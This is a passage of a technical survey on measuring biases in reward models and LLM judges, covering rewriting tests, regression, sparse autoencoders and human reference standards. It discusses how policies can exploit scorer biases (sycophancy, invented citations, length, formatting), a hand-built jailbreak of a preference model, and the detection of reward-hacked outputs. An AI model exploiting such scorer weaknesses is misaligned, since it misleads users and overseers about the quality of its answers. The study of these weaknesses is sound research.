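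To see which biases were easy to remove, they edited the reward models' internal activations. They averaged the final-layer activations for long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to a vector $p$ of length one. They then replaced each activation $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$, which removes its component along $p$. This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. A similar correction for uncertainty brought the average penalty for hesitant correct answers close to zero in the recent models. Position bias shrank in only some models.

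The correction did not cleanly remove sycophancy. On BigBench, a varied collection of tasks, the edit made Skywork-Qwen-8B side with wrong suggestions less often, down from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, it also accepted correct suggestions less often, down from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that represents agreement with the user apparently also carries useful information. A preference for the writing style of particular language models seemed similarly entangled with content, though Fein and colleagues measured that preference with correlations, not edits.

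### The objection that the edits look unnatural

People and language models rarely write text like a program with "# good" after every line. Reward models learn from ordinary responses, so their scores for such odd text may reflect unfamiliarity more than any preference. If so, the test is weak evidence of how a reward model scores the responses that a policy writes.

This objection applies strongly to the gender and race tests in JudgeBiasBench, which add a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better response and leave the other unchanged. The race test reversed 55.0% of the correct rankings of one reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2. Zhou and colleagues take such results as evidence of discriminatory associations. But assistants rarely begin an answer by stating their race, and a reward model might lower the score for any irrelevant personal remark.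 Testing this would require a control with a neutral sentence, such as "I am left-handed", and comparisons between different identities.

Reward models also fail on ordinary rewording. Paraphrasing caused a 16-point drop, although some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, its average drop under the other edits was 8.9 points, compared with 17.1 for a model with standard training. The training included no ciphers or strings of quotation marks, so the failures on strange text and on ordinary rewording probably share a cause.

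Another way to check whether a score changed only because the edit looks strange is to edit in both directions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) starts from one baseline answer and makes a positive and a negative version for each of seven biases. If the judge only penalizes strange-looking edits, both versions should score lower than the baseline. If it rewards the attribute, one should score higher and the other lower. Four of the seven kinds of edit use fixed templates and leave the body of the answer unchanged. The other three rewrite the answer, and a human evaluation found no measurable change in its perceived quality.

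Researchers can also ask people whether the edits read naturally. Two annotators checked 100 rewritten pairs from JudgeBiasBench and judged that 95% contained the intended attribute and were fluent and faithful to the original. They judged that the better response was still better in 97%. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked 50 examples of each of three edits to factual or mathematical answers and found that the edited answers read naturally and kept the original facts.

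Unfamiliarity with the edited text does not easily explain these results. When wrong answers had invented citations and correct ones had none, the judge Gemma 4 26B chose the correct answer only 51.0% of the time. When wrong answers sounded confident and correct ones hesitant, it chose correctly 92.8% of the time on questions from the same dataset, so it could probably identify most of the correct answers. Warning it about authority bias raised its accuracy in the citation test from 51.0% to 74.8%. The judge could therefore process the edited text well enough, but gave the citations too much weight. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness to a lesser degree, with an accuracy of 78.8% before the warning and 90.6% after it.

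Wu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar text matters too, because a policy will exploit whatever errors it can reach. How much it matters depends on how often the base policy writes such text. Suppose the base policy labels its code "good" once in a million responses, and the label adds 3 points to the reward. The ideal solution from the first section multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta = 2$, the 3 extra points multiply the odds by $e^{2 \times 3} = e^6$, or about 400, so the label still appears only about once in 2,500 responses. For a habit that starts at 1%, the same advantage would raise the share to about 80%. The base policy's habits don't limit text that someone has optimized to fool the scorer, because its author doesn't depend on that policy to produce it.

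Natural-looking edits are also harder to check. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) points out that studies of judge bias usually assume their test items are sound, and that faults in mechanical edits can at least be found. A short program can confirm that every line ends in "# bad", but not that a fluent rewrite preserved quality. *BiasScope* (2026), which uses a language model to add biases to wrong answers, checked for this problem and found that the rewriting occasionally changed whether an answer was correct, though this effect was far smaller than the changes in the judges' error rates. The paper also shortened the rewritten answers and compared them with answers that had only been lengthened, and concluded that length alone did not explain the additional errors.

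## Regressing scores on measured features

Regression works with existing responses, whereas rewriting and invariance tests require new text. The researcher measures several features of each response, such as its length and number of bullets, and fits a formula that predicts the score from them. This requires few resources, covers many attributes at once and avoids the off-target changes a rewriter could make. But responses also differ in ways nobody measured, and the researcher can mistake the effect of an unmeasured feature for that of a measured one.

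### The formula and how to read it

The linear model for scores is

$$r(x,y) = b_0 + b_1 f_1(x,y) + \dots + b_m f_m(x,y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the features and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that they don't predict. The usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The coefficient $b_j$ is the predicted difference in score between two responses that differ by one unit in feature $j$ and are equal on every other feature in the formula. If $f_1$ counts bullets and $b_1 = 0.2$, the formula predicts that a response with five bullets will score 1 point higher than one with none.

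Some prompts lead to higher scores than others whatever the response looks like. Subtracting the formula for one response from the formula for another response to the same prompt removes this problem:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_j b_j\,\Delta f_j + \text{error}, \qquad \Delta f_j = f_j(x,y_1) - f_j(x,y_2).$$

The constant $b_0$ cancels, along with anything else that depends only on the prompt. When the data are choices instead of scores, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the predicted difference into a probability:

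$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta f_j\Big).$$

This is a logistic regression on feature differences. Each extra unit of $\Delta f_j$ multiplies the odds that $y_1$ wins by $e^{b_j}$. With $b_1 = 0.2$, five extra bullets multiply the odds by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 73%.

When a regression predicts a reward model's scores, its coefficients describe the reward model. If it predicts annotators' choices instead, they describe data the model might learn from, and the model may fail to learn a pattern in those choices or learn an exaggerated version of it.

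Coefficients for different features also have different units, so a coefficient per bullet can't be compared with one per token. Researchers often standardize the features by dividing each by its standard deviation, so that $b_j$ is the change in score per standard deviation. The ranking of features then depends on how much each one varies in the dataset.

### Agreement with the user in human preference data

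Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to investigate whether human feedback rewards sycophancy, meaning answers that match a user's views at the expense of the truth. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, authoritativeness, humor and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature difference was coded as +1 or −1, or as 0 for a tie.

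Their regression was Bayesian, so it started from a prior, a distribution that describes which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data. They used a Laplace prior, which is symmetric and sharply peaked at zero. The symmetry means each feature is assumed equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the peak pulls weakly supported coefficients toward zero. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single estimate.

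The formula predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices in held-out comparisons, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%. When two responses differed on only one feature, that feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.24. These small effects add up, so a response that won on five features with coefficients that large would have a predicted win rate of 77%. The similar accuracies don't prove that the large model relied on these 23 features, since two models can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different pairs.

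Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. The data also favored truthful responses. Training on such data would therefore reward a policy both for agreeing with the user and for being accurate, and the coefficients alone don't determine what it would do when the two conflict.

The feature for agreement also combines agreeing with users who are right and with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates these cases by accounting for whether the user's claim is valid. In HH-RLHF and two other datasets, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A positive coefficient for agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for flattery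 than it first appears.

### Explaining a judge's scores beyond what it was told to reward

A regression can also start from the property that a scorer is supposed to reward and measure how much other features add. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models against a judge that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful plan or agreement with their politics. A second judge gave each response a harmful exploitation (HEX) score, which rated how far it went along with what the user wanted. Because these users wanted the behavior that HEX measures, one would expect HEX to explain most of their predicted satisfaction.

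The regression covered 15,636 responses to such users. It first used HEX alone, then added text features such as caution phrases, refusals, referrals to a professional, questions, formatting and length. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the regression explains.

| Setting | HEX alone | HEX and text features |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a harmful action the user hasn't tried | 0.291 | 0.477 |
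| Therapy-style chat about an ongoing problem | 0.054 | 0.241 |
| Political questions | 0.652 | 0.698 |

In the political setting, agreement with the user's ideology explains most of the reward, and the text features add little. The text features add about 19 percentage points in each of the two advice settings. Phrases such as "it's crucial" lowered the reward in all three settings, and asking the user questions raised it in both advice settings. A policy could therefore gain reward by asking questions, which is harmless. In the political setting, words such as "however" unexpectedly raised the reward. The researchers read the responses and found that many mentioned the opposing view before explaining why the user was right.

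Eshuijs and colleagues chose the text features after reading the responses whose reward differed most from what would be expected from HEX. This is a sensible way to find features, but it accounts for part of the gain in $R^2$, so a new set of responses would give a fairer estimate.

The $R^2$ of 0.054 in the therapy setting could be low because HEX varied little among the responses, rather than because the judge gave little weight to encouragement. Suppose each HEX point adds 0.5 to the reward, and everything else contributes a variance of 1. If HEX has a standard deviation of 2, it contributes a variance of $(0.5 \times 2)^2 = 1$, and $R^2$ is 0.50. If the policies rarely write harmful responses and the standard deviation is only 0.5, $R^2$ falls to 0.06 with the same judge. The researchers suggest this explanation and caution that their coefficients describe only what was rewarded among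 the responses their models produced.

Responses from the same policy resemble each other, so treating all 15,636 responses as independent would make the error margins too narrow. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly drew 11 policies at random, with replacement, and refitted the formula to those policies' responses. Any regression of scores on features of responses from a few models needs a similar correction.

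### Features left out of the formula

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for each bullet and 0.5 for each relevant fact. A researcher counts the bullets in four responses but not the facts.

| Response | Bullets | Facts (not measured) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 4.0 |

The responses without bullets average 1.0, and those with five bullets average 3.5. The regression therefore gives $2.5/5 = 0.5$ points per bullet, two and a half times the true value.

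To see where the extra 0.3 comes from, write the true score as $r = \beta_B B + \beta_F F$, where $B$ is the number of bullets and $F$ the number of facts. The number of facts rises with the number of bullets, so write $F = a + \delta B + u$, where $u$ is unrelated to $B$. Substituting gives

$$r = \beta_F a + (\beta_B + \beta_F\,\delta)\,B + \beta_F u.$$

The estimated coefficient is therefore $\beta_B + \beta_F\,\delta$, where the second term is the omitted-variable bias. Responses with five bullets have three more facts on average, so $\delta = 0.6$ and the bias is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. This is the regression version of the confounding between length and correctness described earlier. If the omitted feature lowers the score, the bias is negative.

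Counting the facts fixes this only if the counts are accurate. Suppose they contain random errors whose variance is as large as the real variance in facts among responses with the same number of bullets. The estimate per bullet then falls only from 0.5 to 0.35, so half of the bias remains. Language models often supply the measurements, and they can make errors. For example, GPT-4 may label a response more truthful partly because it is better written.

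Omitting a variable can make a coefficient misleading, as an example from real preference data shows. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between responses written to reflect diverse values. With length held constant, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, and the regression had not controlled for relevance. A reward model trained on these comparisons could still learn to penalize sustainability, even where it is relevant.

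Sharma and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to hidden confounders by removing measured features from the regression and checking whether the other coefficients changed. The individual effects varied, but the overall pattern was similar. This suggests that hidden confounders resembling the measured features wouldn't change the pattern much, but a quite different confounder still might.

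Adding features to the regression doesn't always improve it. Suppose agreeing with the user makes a response sound friendlier. If the regression also includes friendliness, the coefficient for agreement excludes any reward that comes from the response sounding friendlier. This is appropriate for isolating the effect of agreement itself, but it understates how much reward a policy would gain by agreeing more.

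### Features that move together

Two features are collinear when one nearly determines the other, as with token count and word count. The regression can then estimate their combined effect well, but the data contain little information about how much each one contributes. At a correlation of 0.95, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 3.2 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, and offsetting that increase would take about ten times as much data.

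*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model to 50 features that a language model pipeline generated. On comparisons from Reddit, the coefficient is −0.172 for "provides minimal detail and context" and 0.170 for "is longer and more detailed". These features are close to opposites, and adding detail to a response would usually change both, so neither coefficient alone measures the effect of detail.

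Sharma and colleagues had two features for agreement, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user implied. The estimates for the two were negatively correlated, so they reported only the combined effect. Eshuijs and colleagues used both the number of question marks and the rate of questions starting with words like "what". Only the rate was significant when users asked for advice on a new action, and only the number of question marks was significant in the therapy setting. This difference doesn't establish that the judge favored different kinds of question in the two settings, because each coefficient may have absorbed the effect that both features share.

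### Curves, interactions and SHAP

A linear formula assigns every extra word the same value. If a reward model gives 1.0 to answers of 100 words, 2.0 to answers of 300 words and 1.0 to answers of 500 words, the fitted slope is zero, although length strongly affects the score. Adding the square of the length to the formula would reveal the curve.

Features can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt to reward models trained on HH-RLHF, and found that each had a weak effect by itself but their interactions mattered. An effect can also depend on who is judging. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

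A small neural network can fit curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance, but it has no single coefficient for each feature. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, instead divides each prediction among the features. It adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a network predicts 0 points for a short response with or without a list, 1 for a long response without a list and 3 for a long response with one. For the long response with a list, length adds 1 point if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 2. The list adds 0 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its value is 1. The two values add up to the prediction of 3.

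SHAP explains the fitted network, so it inherits any omitted-variable bias in the fit. The values also depend on what the network was trained to predict, which need not be a reward score. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained one kind of reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. This gave three outcomes for each comparison:

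- training memorization, the average probability that the reward models gave to the human's choice after training on that comparison;
- test generalization, the same average for the reward models that had not trained on it;
- counterfactual memorization, the first minus the second.

The researchers used networks to regress each outcome on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 84 features, plus information such as which model had written each response. In PRISM, the networks reached an $R^2$ on held-out comparisons of 0.56 for training memorization, 0.52 for test generalization and 0.39 for the difference between the two. A positive SHAP value for length in the test generalization regression means that reward models were more likely to rank an unseen pair correctly, not that length raised the score.

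Reward models tended to correctly rank pairs they hadn't trained on when annotators had chosen the longer or more complex response, but they often had to memorize the pairs where annotators had chosen the simpler one. They had apparently learned "longer is better" as a general rule and memorized the exceptions, so they would mostly apply the rule when scoring a policy's new responses.

In PRISM, whose responses came from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote a response was the strongest predictor. Few regressions on preference data include this feature. If annotators like one model's answers for their accuracy, and that model also uses many headings, a regression that includes neither the model's identity nor accuracy may attribute the preference to headings. Verhoeven and colleagues say that their results are associations, not causal estimates.

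### Learning the features from the data

In most of these regressions, someone had to think of the features first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them instead. It is a small network trained to rebuild a list of numbers, such as a reward model's internal activity for one response, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the internal activity, written as a vector, then

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i + c.$$

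Each dictionary entry $d_i$ is also a vector, and $a_i$ measures how strongly that entry is active in this response. Most of the $a_i$ are zero. To name an entry, researchers collect responses in which it is strongly active and ask a language model what those responses have in common.

This is useful because the last step of most reward models is linear. The final layer multiplies the internal activity by a fixed vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant, so $r = w^\top h + b$. Substituting the sum for $h$ gives

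$$r \approx \sum_i a_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top c + b.$$

The number $w^\top d_i$ is the same for every response, so the score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each entry. Suppose $w = (2, -1)$ and the entries are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each unit of the first entry adds 2 points to the score, and each unit of the second adds $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. If a response has activities of 1.5 and 2, the contributions are 3.0 and 0.8, which total 3.8. Scaling each entry by its activity and adding the results gives $h = (2.7, 1.6)$, and $w^\top h$ is also 3.8.

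These weights follow from the reward head and the dictionary, so they don't have to be estimated from data as in a regression. The split can still mislead, because the rebuilt vector may miss part of $h$ that affects the score, and an entry's name may be wrong. The split is also additive only for activity immediately before the linear layer, since earlier activity passes through nonlinear steps first.

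*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early application from 2024, describes sparse autoencoder features that raised or lowered the score from a 7-billion-parameter preference model. It also describes a "jailbreak" response written by hand using reward-relevant features.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) built in. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from the middle of a Llama-3 model, discarded all the later layers, and trained a linear layer directly on the SAE's feature activations. The score is exactly the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, with no reconstruction error. Changing a feature's weight therefore affects only the scores of responses in which that feature is active. Changing the weights of some safety-related features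 shifted scores substantially on the targeted dataset and hardly at all on the original one.

The names given to features need checking. For example, GPT-4o described one positively weighted SARM feature as technical and analytical content, but two of its three example passages end with a boxed final answer. Several reward models in reWordBench appeared to reward that box regardless of the mathematics, so the feature may partly represent the box. Adding a box to some answers and removing it from others would test this.

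*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea when the reward model is unavailable. In the ideal solution from the first section, training multiplies a response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The reward is therefore proportional to the log of that factor, plus a constant for each prompt. IR3 uses this relationship to train a new reward model to pick out the trained policy's response from several base policy responses. It then trains an SAE with an extra penalty on rebuilding errors that would change the score. The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones.

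The method needs a small set of known hacked responses to find entries linked to reward hacking. It flags entries that contribute positively to the score on these responses and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, an entry that normally contributes 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would be flagged if it averaged 0.8 on the hacked responses, which is 2.4 standard deviations above normal. The paper reports a precision above 90% for detecting hacked outputs. The hacked examples need to cover varied topics, because if most were about cooking, an entry for cooking could be flagged too.

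Movva and colleagues converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They trained an SAE on the difference between the two embeddings in each comparison, rather than on a reward model's internal activity. The SAE learned 32 entries, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each entry, and a logistic regression predicted the annotators' choices from the entries while controlling for length. Across seven datasets, the entries' improvement over guessing averaged 67% of a reward model's.

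The descriptions have some independent support. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one active entry, compared with 33.3% for an equal number of inactive entries.

The method also found a problem that few people would have thought to check for. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, often because users preferred the unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was most active and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that the feature identified the harmful comparisons, but weaker evidence for the size of its coefficient, because reversing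 those labels also directly teaches the model to prefer refusals.

Dividing a score exactly among a model's parts can be a poor guide to what would change the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) divided the scores of two reward models among their sublayers, the 64 steps that each add something to the final activity. He then swapped one sublayer's activity at a time between the chosen and rejected responses and recorded how much the score changed. In one comparison, the last feed-forward sublayer of a Skywork reward model contributed 5.60 points, more than any other, but swapping any of the last few feed-forward sublayers had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward sublayer changed the score by 30.31 points, because every later step depends on it.

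Nadaf ranked sublayers by contribution and by swapping effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. These numbers are rough because the test covered only three comparisons per model and used sublayers instead of SAE entries, but the distinction between contribution and causal effect also applies to SAE entries.

### Choosing between regression and rewriting

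Regression is the better choice when no rewriter could make the edit cleanly. When GPT-4o made an answer less helpful, it lost the list of songs and couldn't restore it, whereas a regression can compare answers that already differ in helpfulness. Regression is also more practical for studying human preferences because it can use annotators' past choices, whereas rewriting would require them to judge every rewritten pair again. Screening dozens of attributes with regression takes roughly as much work as labeling them once.

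A regression on bullets alone can also be closer to what a developer needs to predict best-of-N selection, which depends on the effect of bullets together with the facts that tend to accompany them. Controlling for facts would remove their contribution. The "biased" estimate of 0.5 points per bullet is therefore the right one for this purpose, as long as the regression uses responses from the same policy and the same kinds of prompt.

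Regression misleads most when the attribute tends to accompany quality that nobody can measure well, as length, formatting and confident tone often do. More data doesn't correct this, and a high $R^2$ doesn't rule it out. Rewriting is better here, provided someone checks the rewrites. Regression also can't estimate the effect of an attribute that hardly varies in the data, such as triple spaces between words.

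## When a preference is a bias and when it tracks quality

Rewriting and regression can show that a list raises a response's score by half a point, but not whether it should. The increase may be justified for a recipe but not for a eulogy. To call an effect a bias, researchers need a reference standard for which response should score higher. The usual choices are the majority view of human raters, a stronger judge, a known correct answer and a written specification.

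*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, tests whether a model that both writes and grades answers favors its own. It measures self-bias as how often the grader picks its own answer minus how often the gold label does. If a grader picks its own answers 70% of the time and the gold labels favor them 65% of the time, the self-bias is 5 percentage points. The same subtraction works for any attribute, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the gold labels.

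### Four reference standards

The majority view among humans is a natural standard for judging reward models, since they learn from human choices. Shapira and colleagues point out that when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test, a bias means that someone specified the check badly, whereas a systematic tilt in a reward based on human preferences reflects the people who gave the feedback. A reward model that copied those people perfectly would therefore meet the majority standard while also copying their mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that length confounds human judgments too. The majority view also depends on who the annotators are. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of answers to opinion questions with the views of different social groups, and found that the models consistently favored some groups' opinions.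 Annotators drawn mainly from those groups would be unlikely to notice this bias.

Human votes are expensive, so Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead. They expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly aligned with human values, and they print example pairs so that readers can check its verdicts. But even strong judges have biases. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude-3.7-Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of those they tested. If a judge and a reward model share a bias, comparing them can't reveal it.

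Fein and colleagues use known correctness as the standard in their length and sycophancy tests. This avoids questions of taste but gives no way to choose between two correct answers. Liu and colleagues found that one reward model, tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm, strongly preferred code-only answers to coding tasks over answers with explanations. They call this a bias that their benchmark, RM-Bench, doesn't cover. But an explanation doesn't change whether a program is correct, and an experienced programmer might also prefer code alone.

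A written specification, such as a grading rubric or a developer's rules for its model, can cover questions with no correct answer, and writing it down makes its values open to criticism. However, anything its writers left out has no effect on the judgment, and someone still has to decide what a word like "concise" requires in a given answer.

The choice among these standards can completely change the verdict. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four assistants built on GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a baseline with no special instructions, and two sycophantic ones told to agree with the user, either softly or strongly. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the assistants and rated it. In another, 198 people each used one for feedback on two emails they had written. A language model that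 was not shown which assistant had helped then graded the emails against the rubric for the TOEFL English test.

| Standard | Objective | Baseline | Softly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after a user repeatedly pushes back | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| User satisfaction, compared with baseline (five-point scale) | −0.64 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Quality of the final email, compared with baseline (0 to 5) | +0.03 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

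The objective assistant had the highest accuracy and the lowest approval, while the rubric showed no detectable difference among the four assistants. These results don't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark, not the policy discussions. The instructions also changed the assistants' tone, so participants may have disliked how the objective assistant disagreed. The rubric graded the users' emails, so it tested the assistants' replies only indirectly.

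Showing that a scorer handles style fairly requires some test pairs in which the plainer response is better and some in which the more elaborate one is. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the plainer style, and on a set of human comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted response. A scorer that always chose the plainer response would get a perfect result on both sets.

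### Comparing models with people on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is the most direct attempt to compare scorers with a human majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five attributes that are common in text from language models:

- length, meaning more words without more substance;
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose;
- jargon, meaning unnecessary technical terms;
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user;
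- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

They used 100 prompts for each attribute. For length, structure and jargon, these were one-sentence questions from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 human-written research questions about language processing and 22 generated ones. GPT-4o answered each question, then produced the counterfactual pair with RATE's double rewriting, first strengthening the attribute and then removing it.

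Three people compared the versions in each pair and could call a tie. For four attributes, these were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors did it.

For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the attribute minus the score of the other version. Let $m_i = 1$ if $\Delta s_i > 0$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i = 1$ if the human majority prefers the version with more of the attribute and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

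$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

People also have a skew, which is the average of $h_i$. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the scorer and the majority disagree. Both measures are necessary because equal skews don't imply agreement on individual pairs. For example, if a reward model and the majority each prefer the list in nine pairs out of ten, but the exception is a different pair for each, both skews are 90% and the miscalibration is 20%.

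If the scorer's choices had nothing to do with people's, the expected disagreement, or miscalibration, would be $s(1-h) + (1-s)h$, where $s$ is the scorer's skew and $h$ is the human skew. The last column of the table gives this baseline, and the other columns give averages for four reward models trained on the same preference data.

| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration | Expected if choices were unrelated |
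|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at most 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | lower | above 50% | – |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% |

The upper limit for length comes from the average miscalibration, which is 39.4%. A reward model with a skew near 50% can still be biased, as it is for jargon. These models chose the technical version about half the time, but people chose it only about a fifth of the time. The models were also no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people preferred the jargon.

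Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. This is a problem for the stronger-judge standard, because the reward models favored agreement about as much as they should according to the human votes, but far too little according to any of these judges.

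The paper also measures each attribute in both responses, for example by counting tokens, and correlates the difference with which response was chosen. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation is +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the attributes as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because on average people slightly preferred less of these attributes while the models preferred more. People's preferences varied by attribute, however, and they clearly liked structure.

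When people and models judge the same pairs, an unintended change to the text can make them disagree only if they react to it differently. Measuring a score change alone lacks this advantage. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise also gains a recommended duration, two types of exercise and a remark about cortisol, but people voted on that same text. Such changes can still lead researchers to blame the wrong attribute for a disagreement.

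### How much 100 pairs can show

A proportion $p$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. With 100 pairs, the margin is 9.8 points for a proportion of 50%, 6.0 points for 89.5% and 7.0 points for 15%. The reward models' 60.1% skew for length is therefore barely distinguishable from no preference. Averaging four reward models reduces the error only a little, because all four scored the same pairs.

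The gap between the models' skew and people's is more informative. For each pair, $m_i - h_i$ is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is the skew gap $d$, and the average of its square is the miscalibration $M$, so the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(M-d^2)/n}$. For length, $d$ is 0.264 and $M$ is at most 0.44, which gives a margin of about 12 points. The 26-point gap is well outside that margin, as is the similar gap for jargon, but differences of 5 points could be sampling noise. Reducing the margin on a proportion near 50% to 3 points would take about 1,070 pairs, or 3,200 votes.

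Disagreement among the voters adds a further limit. Bharadwaj and colleagues removed pairs with tied or fully split votes, which left between 85 and 98 for each attribute. They then reported an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. An agreement rate of $a$ means that a share $3a-2$ of the pairs had unanimous votes:

| Attribute | Pairs kept | Agreement rate | Unanimous votes |
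|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 57% |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 16% |

Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time, or slightly less often if they sometimes called a tie. The votes on length and sycophancy are therefore no more consistent than coin flips. The high agreement on vagueness comes from three co-authors who considered it a flaw, so it is weaker evidence of what other readers would choose.

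The votes on length still show that people mildly prefer the shorter versions on average, but they give almost no information about which pairs are exceptions. If every voter had a 61% chance of choosing the shorter version, whatever the pair, the majority would choose it about 66% of the time, as it did. Bharadwaj and colleagues state that an ideal model would have zero miscalibration, but votes like these make that unattainable. A scorer that always chose the shorter version would still disagree with the majority in 33.7% of pairs, which isn't far below the reward models' rate. For sycophancy, the measured 40.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is compatible with the 50% expected from random choices.

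### Lists as the test case

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the largest skew of the five. Structure also had the lowest miscalibration, because people preferred the lists about as often, so a large skew alone does not show that a preference is a bias. For short factual questions like these, most of the preference for lists is probably justified.

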